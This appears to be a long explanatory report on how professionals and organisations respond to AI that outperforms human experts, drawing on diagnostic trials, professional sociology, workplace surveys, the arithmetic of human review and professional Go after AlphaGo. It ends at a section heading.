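# How professionals and organisations respond to AI that outperforms human experts

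## What it means for AI to outperform experts, and what an organisation can do about it

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a trial in *Science* of an AI system that works through a medical case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. When Microsoft released an early version of the study in 2025, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the doctors had worked without books or colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

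AI systems now outperform most trained professionals at tasks in many fields, including reading scans, proving theorems and finding flaws in software. Some of these professionals welcome the help, while others fear for their work. People commonly demand that a qualified person check whatever the AI produces. Hospitals, banks, journals and software companies then have to decide who does the checking and find out whether it helps.

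### Better than whom, and at what

An AI system outperforms experts when it scores better than qualified practitioners on a stated task under stated conditions. This is much narrower than doing their whole job better. The dispute over the Microsoft result is largely about the conditions.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system solved 85.5% of the cases at its most accurate setting, while the average doctor solved 19.9% and the best doctor 41%. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases and the system was tested on all 304, but AI systems did, if anything, better on the 56. The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, so beating the best of them does not show that the system would beat the best diagnosticians in the field.

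AI that outperforms a single doctor may not outperform a team. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the proper comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's generalists and specialists together. The 2026 trial did not include specialist teams either. It does answer part of the earlier criticism, because access to references raised the doctors' scores by 14 points, so the conditions plainly mattered, but still left them 47 points behind. The right comparison depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. A system that beats the average generalist is already of great interest to a clinic with one doctor and no specialist within a day's travel, but it may not be to a teaching hospital.

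In mathematics, it is possible to show that AI outperforms experts without a comparison group. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. No mathematician had managed to disprove it. *Shock, vindication, regret* (AFP, 2026) reports scientists' reactions.

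The task also matters. A test in the narrow sense, such as a multiple-choice exam, gives the candidate all the facts of a case, while a simulation requires the candidate to find them. In Microsoft's simulation, a second language model held the case file, disclosed findings only on request, and made up plausible results for examinations that the original article had not reported. In real practice, patients may be vague, frightened or healthy. No patient in the simulation was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones, but according to EconoTimes the company has given no start date.

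A good score in one setting may not carry over to another. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is essentially prediction, because declaring a system fit for its purpose means forecasting how it will do on untried cases. The forecast needs external validity, meaning that a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. An average score is a weak basis for this forecast because it depends on how hard the test questions happened to be. Burden imagines a chess program that can beat a world champion and lose to an amateur. Its average score might be excellent, but its owner would still not know when to rely on it.

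Generative AI can currently handle some tasks that seemed to need a human, but it fails at others that look easy. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "jagged frontier", a phrase taken from earlier researchers. A person who supervises such a system cannot assume that it will fail where a junior colleague would.

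### Why professions claim the work

A high score on a test does not give anyone the right to do the work. Someone who could pass every medical examination still may not prescribe without a licence. Professional jurisdiction is a profession's recognised claim to the exclusive right to do a certain kind of work. The usual starting point on the subject is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), a comparative history of professions in England, France and America.

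Abbott treats the professions as rivals for problems that people need solved. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of his book of the same name, describes two outcomes of this rivalry: psychotherapists took work from the clergy, whereas lawyers and accountants reached an agreement. Many occupations defend their territory, but Abbott distinguishes professions by their members' ability to extend it by "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". Their principles are general enough to apply to problems they have not met before.

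Professionals use that knowledge in diagnosis, treatment and inference. In diagnosis, the professional sorts the client's trouble into one of the profession's own categories, so that a cough becomes pneumonia and a quarrel becomes a breach of contract. Treatment is what the professional then does or prescribes. Inference is the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment when no rule settles the matter. Faulconbridge and colleagues, following Abbott, say that the profession's jurisdiction depends on individual professionals being able to claim the expertise for all three. This is because few clients can tell whether a lawyer's reasoning was sound, so they need a member of the profession both to do the work and to judge it. To demand that doctors supervise a diagnostic system is to claim the role of judging the work for the profession when its role in doing the work is in doubt.

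A profession can also lose jurisdiction over work to less qualified people. Librarians once regarded cataloguing as an esoteric skill, but after they codified it, the work passed to clerical staff. Generative AI may have a similar effect without anybody writing down the rules. Older software searched and sorted, and the accountant or lawyer using it had to interpret the results. Faulconbridge and colleagues observe that the newer systems appear able to interpret and advise, and anyone who can type a question can use them. Because an AI system holds no licence and makes no claim to the work itself, the profession's rival is whoever can now do the work with its help, perhaps a less qualified occupation, a software company or the client.

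Professionals have more than income at stake, because their identity comes from mastering these tasks over a long apprenticeship. None of this shows that a profession's objections are wrong. Doctors with an interest in the outcome may still have found a real flaw in a study, and Abbott's theory is of little help in deciding whether they have. According to the 2019 review, the theory can predict where a fight over jurisdiction will break out but not who will win.

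### From refusal to autonomy

An organisation can refuse the system and keep its existing division of labour, along with its existing errors. It can also use the system as an adviser, which a professional consults before making the decision. It can go further and let the AI produce the answer, with a person approving or correcting each output before it takes effect. This is called having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Finally, the organisation can use autonomous AI, whose decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one.

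Ways of dividing decisions between a person and an AI differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the AI only advises, no decision is made. If a person must approve each output, the case waits. If the person only watches, the AI's decision goes through, whether the person agreed with it or wasn't paying attention. A hybrid is a person and an AI system that decide the same case together, whichever goes first. An override is any case where a person replaces the AI's answer with another, whether or not the new answer is right.

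Few organisations need to choose one arrangement for all their work. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick, who writes on AI at work and sorts tasks into those a person keeps ("Just Me"), those a person delegates and then checks carefully, and those a person automates and does not check. One professional may have tasks of each kind in a single morning.

An autonomous system can still have people responsible for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow the system's results over many patients and retrain or redesign it if those results worsen. An organisation might keep only systemic oversight. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking through formal verification, in which a program such as Lean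 checks every step of a proof, but no such tool exists for diagnoses.

In some places, the law limits the choice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require human oversight of high-risk systems. But requiring oversight does not make it effective. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers must be able to notice when something is wrong and have the authority, skill and time to act on it. They warn of arrangements in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

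### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Even diligent reviewers can show it, because people are bad at long stretches of passive watching, and an employer who sets targets for cases cleared per hour in effect rewards them for agreeing with the machine. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it is better than the alternative. The same reviewer may show both, approving the fiftieth routine case with too little checking and rejecting the one answer that looks odd but is correct.

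Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a machine. It works more slowly than the other two and is a problem for any plan that relies on human review, because the reviewer has to be competent. A related problem is that some people have never had the skill. Faulconbridge and colleagues note that the first uses of generative AI fall heavily on the typical tasks of junior professionals. Juniors have traditionally learned by doing those tasks.

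### The arithmetic of review

In August 2026 a trade magazine for doctors published an article titled *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026). The question has a definite answer for the simplest kind of review, in which a person looks at each of the AI's answers and either keeps or replaces it.

A reviewer can change the result in two ways only. Some of the AI's wrong answers become right, and some of its right answers become wrong. (If the reviewer replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one, accuracy stays where it was, so spotting an error does not count as correcting it.) The first group is a share of the AI's errors and the second a share of its successes, which gives:

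change in accuracy = (AI error rate × share of errors corrected) − (AI success rate × share of correct answers wrongly overridden)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. These figures are hypothetical. Over 2,000 cases, this reviewer would have the following effect on four systems of different quality.

| Accuracy of AI alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after review | Break-even override rate |
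|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 of 400 | 80 of 1,600 | 84% | 10% |
| 90% | 80 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 40 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 92.25% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 8 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | 94.45% | 0.4% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, and only the AI's accuracy differs. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. At these rates, the reviewer stops helping once the AI is right about 89% of the time.

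The last column shows how often the reviewer could wrongly override a correct answer without doing net harm. For the 95% system, setting the two halves of the formula equal gives 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%, which is roughly one in every 48 correct answers. Even a reviewer who corrected every error would make this system worse if they wrongly overrode more than about 5.3% of its correct answers.

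The formula does not include the reviewer's own accuracy when working alone. A reviewer who replaced every answer would bring the result to their own level, and one who replaced none would leave it at the AI's. Review improves on the AI only when the reviewer overrides mainly answers that the AI got wrong. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve its results, given a good sense of where it goes wrong.

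The biases described above affect these shares. Under complete automation bias, reviewers never override the system, so both shares are zero and the organisation pays for a review that changes nothing. Algorithm aversion raises the share of correct answers wrongly overridden. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may not help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which implies that a reviewer who needs less evidence before stepping in will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. To improve one share without worsening the other, reviewers need better training or better information, such as an accurate indication of how uncertain the system is.

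Most seriously, the formula ignores that some errors do more harm than others. With the 95% system, the reviewer corrects 40 answers and introduces 95 errors, so review is still worthwhile if the errors it removes are, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as those it adds. A hospital could reasonably accept the lower score if review prevents missed cancers and the errors it adds are unnecessary second scans. The formula also ignores the reviewer's time and the option of sending only doubtful cases to a person.

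The calculation also assumes that both shares stay fixed as the AI improves, but they may well not. The errors that remain in a very good system may be the ones a person is least able to see, and a reviewer who meets one error in a hundred cases may stop looking for them. However, the calculation covers only normal operation. Performance can drift as patients or equipment change, and an attacker can tamper with the inputs. A reviewer who lowers accuracy by 2.75 points in normal operation might prevent a far greater loss by noticing such a failure early, provided the reviewer has not stopped checking after months of correct answers.

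## What surveys and experiments show about workers' and managers' reactions

Psychologists were studying how people respond to superior machines before today's AI systems existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do once admitted, and choose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model work, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts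 less accurate.

Later work made both results look less general. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that participants were far more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (2025), Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen treat the choice as a trade-off between keeping control of a decision and getting the best outcome, which means that someone may turn down an algorithm while knowing it is better.

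People may object to an AI system because they doubt that it is better, because they fear for their own position, or because they want a person to answer for the decision. Surveys often record all three as distrust or resistance, but each reason calls for a different response. Better test results should reduce doubts about the system, but they would probably make people more afraid for their positions and would not help a patient who wants to know whom to complain to.

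### Doubt that the AI is better

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs from 1 to 5 on how much they would want an AI system to do them, assuming it could do them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers who were open to automating a task most often said that it would free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3.

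The rating question assumes that the AI can do the task, so a worker who accepts that premise and still gives a low rating must have a reason other than doubt about the AI's ability. When workers instead answered an open question about how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% (about one in eight of all workers) distrusted the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% (about one in 16 of all workers) feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% said that AI lacked human qualities. Distrust was therefore the most common complaint in the open answers, but workers were still neutral or negative about automating just over half of the tasks when the rating question assumed that the AI could do them.

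Workers in the survey were also less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they worried about job loss (−0.22). Their willingness was even more weakly correlated with AI's ability to do the work, as judged by 52 AI researchers and practitioners (0.17). All three correlations are weak, so most of the variation between tasks has some other source. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have held back because they feared for their jobs or suspected surveillance.

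Many professionals seem to use AI despite having doubts about it. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,800 people in law, tax, accounting, compliance and related fields in 62 countries, 74% use AI tools several times a week. Yet 91% have felt some frustration at the gap between the value they expect from AI and what they get. More than a third use tools that their organisation has not approved, or use AI in ways it cannot see. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these professions, so it stands to benefit from a finding that they are frustrated with the tools they have. The finding on unapproved use is harder to dismiss, because respondents had little to gain by admitting it. It also means that much of the AI work that staff do may fall outside their employer's rules for human review.

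People may point out an AI's weaknesses because they feel threatened by it. The social psychologist Erik Santoro told Stanford University's business school that people seemed defensive when they discussed the victories of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players. "The talk would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do," he said. His observation is informal, but it is a reason to be cautious about taking the doubts people express in surveys at face value.

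### Fear for one's position

An experiment from the summer of 2026 comes closer to measuring the fear directly. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, recruited 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing. Each dealt with a simulated problem from their own occupation, such as a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the participant had authority to approve. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated co-workers. A language model condensed their answers into reusable guidance, which they could correct. The researchers then asked whether the company could store the material for others to use. They told half the participants, chosen at random, that the users would be AI systems, and told the other half that the users would be human professionals.

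Of the 30 participants in the AI group, 23 agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 in the human group. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether sharing would reduce the influence that their expertise gave them. The average was 4.07 for sharing with AI and 3.10 for sharing with people, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.08 (negligible) to 1.21 (very large). The AI group's average was close to the middle of the scale, so these professionals were on the whole undecided about whether they would lose influence, whereas those sharing with colleagues tended to think they would not.

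In their comments, five people in the AI group and one in the human group worried about being replaced. Others in the AI group questioned whether a machine could handle nuance or emotion. Participants in both groups said they would be more willing to share if they got credit when others used their work, but this mattered much more to the AI group (6.07 against 4.97). The AI group also cared more about being able to correct, restrict or withdraw the material later (6.03 against 5.26). A promise not to use the material to replace workers appealed to both groups, with no reliable difference between them. An employer who wants experts to help train an AI system could offer credit and a right of withdrawal fairly cheaply, but a believable promise about jobs would cost more.

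Employers' hiring plans give some support to fears about AI's effect on jobs, but they are less bleak than the more alarming forecasts. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 about how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level hiring, 63% expected no effect, 31.3% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise, partly because firms would need them to supervise the AI, but the managers did not, on balance, expect to hire more of them. These expectations may turn out wrong, but they give senior professionals little reason to count on future work supervising AI.

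The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The rest read about tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior averaged 3.21 for the standardised tasks and was 0.54 points lower for the complex ones. Juniors' prospects therefore depend partly on the kind of work firms give them. A firm that automates the standardised tasks will also need another way to train people for the complex ones.

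People may also think less of themselves after losing to a machine, whatever happens to their jobs. OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a consulting firm's summary of an academic experiment, describes a visual reasoning game against what participants believed was an AI. The experimenters showed each participant either a win or a loss, with made-up completion times. Those who lost reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions control what happens (4.06 on average against 5.00 for the winners, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). They were also slightly less confident at this kind of task (3.30 against 3.63). General self-confidence and anxiety about AI did not differ between the groups, although people who felt less in control or less competent tended to be more anxious about AI. An earlier paper on the same theme, *Outperformed by AI* (Schaap,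 van de Sande and Schraffenberger, 2024), states in its subtitle that interacting with superhuman AI "changes the way we perceive ourselves".

Losing at almost anything lowers people's confidence, and because every participant faced a supposed AI, the experiment cannot show that losing to a person would have lowered it less. The task was also a short puzzle, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a professional whose skill took 20 years to acquire. OwnYourAI's summary does not give the number of participants.

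Whether AI lowers people's confidence seems to depend on whether they think it is better than they are. In experiments described by NYU Stern, New York University's business school, people saw jokes, stories, poems or art labelled as the work of either an AI or a person. They felt more confident of their own ability after seeing work labelled as AI's, because they saw AI as a lower standard of comparison. The effect differed in science and mathematics, where people think AI is at least as capable as humans. If this explanation is right, creative workers may lose this reassurance as AI improves.

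Regularly using AI may have the opposite effect from losing to it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes people who linked their daily use of AI to greater capability in several areas, including relationships and managing their own emotions. The sample did not include people who had tried AI and given it up, so it provides little evidence of how common such gains are. The two findings are compatible because a chatbot that helps someone write a difficult email is a tool, while the supposed AI in the puzzle game was a rival. At work, the same system can be both. According to *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, the traditional view is that feeling threatened undermines people's confidence, while a competing view holds that a moderate threat can spur them to improve their skills.

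### The wish for someone answerable

After the question about hiring, Rost and Stephany asked the same managers how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically. The average rating was 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks, such as data maintenance. It was only 0.15 points higher for complex tasks, such as individual recommendations, partly because the scale left little room for higher scores.

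Inexperience with AI does not explain this. Two thirds of the respondents used AI daily or several times a week, and they valued review as much as the others did. Firms that used more kinds of AI application valued it slightly more, even though they were also readier to use AI in place of a new employee. Perhaps they had seen more of its mistakes, and had also had to explain one to a customer. We can't distinguish these explanations because managers were not told how accurate the AI was. A better test would be to tell them that the AI makes fewer errors than their own staff, then ask whether a person should still review its work. Managers also didn't have to weigh review against anything else, so they could call it very important without giving anything up.

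Shao and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. They asked workers and AI experts how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need, on a scale from none to essential. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want. But they asked what it would take to complete the task "effectively", so a high answer may simply express doubt about the AI. The experts' answers also describe the AI of early 2025, and Shao and colleagues expected them to become outdated. For example, mathematicians were then one of only two occupations where the experts thought most tasks needed continuous human involvement.

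Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, says that "judgment, relationships and accountability remain human, and that won't change". This is a supplier's reassurance to its customers, not a finding of the survey. It also groups judgement with accountability, although a professional may stay accountable for a decision after a machine has taken over the judgement.

### What clients see

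A professional who works with AI also has to consider how it looks to clients. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 online participants to imagine themselves as patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and showed them a video of a technician who paused at two points where an error was possible. In one version, an AI monitored the scan continuously and gave feedback unprompted. In another, the technician asked the AI for a check. In the third, the technician had no AI and consulted a reference book. Half the participants saw the technician make and correct both errors, and the other half saw no errors. The scan succeeded in every version, and the AI was always right.

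Participants then rated the technician's expertise on a seven-point scale. The table compares their average ratings with those from an earlier experiment on academic advising, which had 157 participants.

| How the expert's work was checked | Ultrasound technician | Academic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.61 | 5.87 |
| By an AI the expert chose to consult | 4.99 | 5.67 |
| By an AI that checked automatically | 5.71 | 5.73 |

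Automatic checking raised the technician's rating by about 1.1 points over having no AI, and by 0.72 points over consulting one. The difference between consulting the AI and having none was too small to distinguish from chance. In advising, the arrangement made no detectable difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that automatic checking makes a medical expert look better, and that choosing to consult an AI does not make one look worse. But the technician without AI was visibly looking things up, and the technician never had to ask for help only under automatic checking, so part of the effect may be that people dislike seeing their technician consult anything. A few participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience, though others thought it conscientious.

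Participants thought less of the technician after an error, even when the AI caught it and the scan turned out well. Their trust in the AI hardly changed. Because the AI never erred, the experiment cannot show whom patients would blame when a technician follows bad advice. The results do suggest why a professional might prefer to hide an AI from patients, or at least not be seen consulting it.

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied three large companies where AI had taken over decisions that staff could not easily overrule but still had to explain. The staff were loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. The researchers observed them for about 380 days, though only about 31 of those were at the bank, and interviewed both the staff and their clients. The sorters' and recruiters' clients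 were managers in the same company.

The seed sorters had judged quality by eye and hand, and the machine's choices often puzzled them. One described disagreeing with it and then hearing from buyers that the seed was good, "meaning the model does it much better than I do". The sorters feared that their expertise was becoming obsolete, and at first they hid the machine's role from managers. They said that a batch had failed on colour or size, regardless of why the model had rejected it. The managers complained because they needed to know what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The sorters then studied the machine's images and worked out which patterns meant, for example, that some seeds would come up late. Managers began to call them whenever a buyer complained, and the sorters' authority grew even though they no longer made the sorting decisions.

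The recruiters took the opposite course and presented the AI's personality scores as objective facts, because managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement. When managers asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a clearer report, which compared candidates with existing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers began using it, and the recruiters felt that managers now valued their advice more. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the gain will not last, because the report does not show how much the recruiters contributed to it, but their fieldwork ended before they could find out.

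The loan consultants fared worst. They turned the screen away from customers and, when the AI's reasons made no sense to them, supplied their own. One said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold on inflation and asked, "How should the customer know?" Most customers applied only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants seldom learned that their explanations had been unconvincing. Some customers decided to try another bank. By 2025, a manager at the bank was worried that people would see no reason to choose a bank with branches and personal advisers over a digital one.

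Mayer and colleagues attribute these outcomes to whether clients respected the staff's expertise and whether the two sides met often enough for the staff to learn what clients needed. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study covered three companies that also differed in many other ways. The bank is the clearest example of how little a human contact may help when that person has no power over the decision. Its customers could ask staff why the AI had turned them down, but the staff sometimes gave them the wrong reasons.

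## Go: ten years of professional play after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have lived with programs that outperform them for ten years, far longer than doctors, mathematicians or programmers have. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles.

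Lee won the fourth game with a move meant to make the program miscalculate, which he would not have tried against a person. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, an account of his memoir, he felt he had cheated. He played the fifth game normally and lost. A year later a stronger version of AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, and few professionals have since doubted that the programs are better.

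### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* quotes him telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". His later explanations are less about losing. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that he had stopped enjoying the game. He told Michelle Kim, in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2026), that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". He also said that he used to inspire fans by advancing the game's techniques, and no longer had that reason to play.

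Before 2016 a top professional did two things: win games, and work out how Go ought to be played. Nobody proposed to give Lee's seat at the board to a machine, so he could have gone on winning games against people. What he lost was the second role. (Mathematicians now face a comparable question, whether their subject exists for human understanding.)

He now teaches at a university and designs board games, and he has sometimes been more hopeful about AI. In August 2026 he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI but said there was no need to panic (Yeon Ji-an, 2026, *I Too Lost My Job to AI*). A month later he said Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they understand AI better and learn from it (Jang Min-kwon, 2026, *AI Advances After AlphaGo*).

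### Studying with a program

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, but programs that anyone could run appeared the same year. This access may have mattered more to professionals than Lee's defeat did. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) concluded in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that people's decisions seem to improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning process. In Go, that means seeing which moves a program considered and how it rated them, without an explanation in words.

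South Korean professionals now mostly use KataGo, a free program that David Wu created and volunteers help to develop. For any position, KataGo displays the probability of winning after each promising move, marks the move it rates highest with a blue spot, and estimates how many points ahead each side is. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz (*go lives*, 2026) that the points estimate made KataGo more useful for study than earlier programs, because people judge a game by counting points. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starts each morning with KataGo and tries to work out why it recommends the moves it does. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go), 37.5% of his moves matched the AI's, against an average of 28.5% for all players.

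Openings have changed the most. Professionals used to rely on principles built up over generations, such as that players should not invade a corner early. Many of those principles turned out to be wrong. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, told Michelle Kim that she needed time "to abandon everything I had learned before". Players now memorise the openings that the programs favour, and the real contest starts in the middle of the game, which has too many possibilities to memorise. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful.

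Morse, by contrast, thinks the programs have given players more choices. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves, usually in one corner, that players once tended to complete routinely. He says players learned from the programs that they can break off any joseki early if the position on the rest of the board justifies it. Ke's complaint and Morse's observation can both be accurate, since a strong player may well use this freedom while others recite memorised moves.

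### Whether players have improved

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to score the quality of each decision:

decision quality = 100 − (win probability after the program's best move − win probability after the player's move)

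If the program's choice would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their database and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that first departs at move 9 scores 51.

Professional players made better and more novel decisions after superhuman programs arrived, and novel moves became more closely associated with good ones. Scientific American reported that after 2017 most novel moves came within the first 35 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore, and that this improved their decisions.

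The novelty measure uses a database of games between people, so a professional who copies a program's unfamiliar opening scores the same as one who invents it. Measured novelty can therefore rise while openings look more and more alike to spectators.

The study also covers only the first 60 moves, and games played to the end last around 240. A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale points out in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same research group had earlier found no improvement after move 60. In a tournament game, the blogger makes perhaps five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves and plays the others from memory. On this reading, professionals have memorised the programs' favourite openings but have not improved at the later part of the game, which usually decides the result.

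Shin and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reasoned that if players were merely remembering moves, the improvement would disappear once a game left the program's preferred line or reached a position that nobody had recorded, and would shrink between moves 20 and 60. They found neither effect. The blogger replies that this test suits chess, where players memorise whole positions, but not Go, where they memorise one corner at a time. By move 7, one of the blogger's practice games had reached a position that was not in a database of 80,000 games. Yet through move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

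This reply seems right about the tests, which cannot separate understanding from memory if a "new" position is made up of familiar corners. But it does not show that players have stopped improving after move 60. As the blogger explains in an appendix, a one-point mistake early in a close game can lower a player's win probability by 10 to 20 percentage points, but once one side is far ahead, much larger mistakes hardly change it. Better play late in a game would therefore be hard to detect. Measuring mistakes in points, which KataGo can estimate, would be a fairer test.

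Players' accounts of their own learning also suggest that they imitate AI moves without fully understanding them. Kim Chae-young describes studying with AI as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that the best players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the programs' moves. This may change, as in 2024 DeepMind researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess, and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles.

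### Who gained from the programs

For decades, training meant studying under leading male players, and women had little access to the circles where the strongest men practised. Anyone with a computer can now train with an AI program. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs in 2024 as the only woman in the field. Two players' successes are weak evidence that AI has helped women in general, but Kim said that when she analysed leading men's games with AI, she saw that players she had thought invincible made mistakes.

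People disagree about whether the programs have narrowed the gap in strength between players overall. Michelle Kim reports that they have, by helping everyone to perfect their openings. Lee said in a July 2026 lecture that the gap has widened because the leading players make better use of AI (*Seoul Shinmun*, *Lee Sedol Marks Ten Years Since the AlphaGo Match*, 2026). Both could be right about different parts of the game, since anyone can memorise an opening, but probably only a strong player can learn from a program's unexplained judgements in the middle of a game.

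### Keeping programs out of tournaments

Professionals may use any program before and after a game, but not during it. The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that they play tournament games in person and that organisers take precautions against cheating. He doubts that cheating is common enough to explain why professionals' decisions have improved.

Organisers have good reason to control the playing room instead of relying on analysis of the moves to catch cheats. Decision quality scores can distinguish experts who play honestly from experts who use AI, but cheating in a particular game is harder to prove now that honest players have memorised so many of the programs' moves. A player whose opening closely matches KataGo's choices may only have studied them.

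Online play is more exposed to cheating. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale met an old acquaintance, formerly a fairly strong amateur, who had reached the highest rank on a Go server and credited his progress to studying with AI. His games showed that he had cheated in all of them. The blogger has noticed that such players often believe they are still making their own decisions, although they nearly always play the program's first suggestion. This is an unusually pure case of automation bias, since no employer is pressing them to hurry.

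### The 2026 match and the audience

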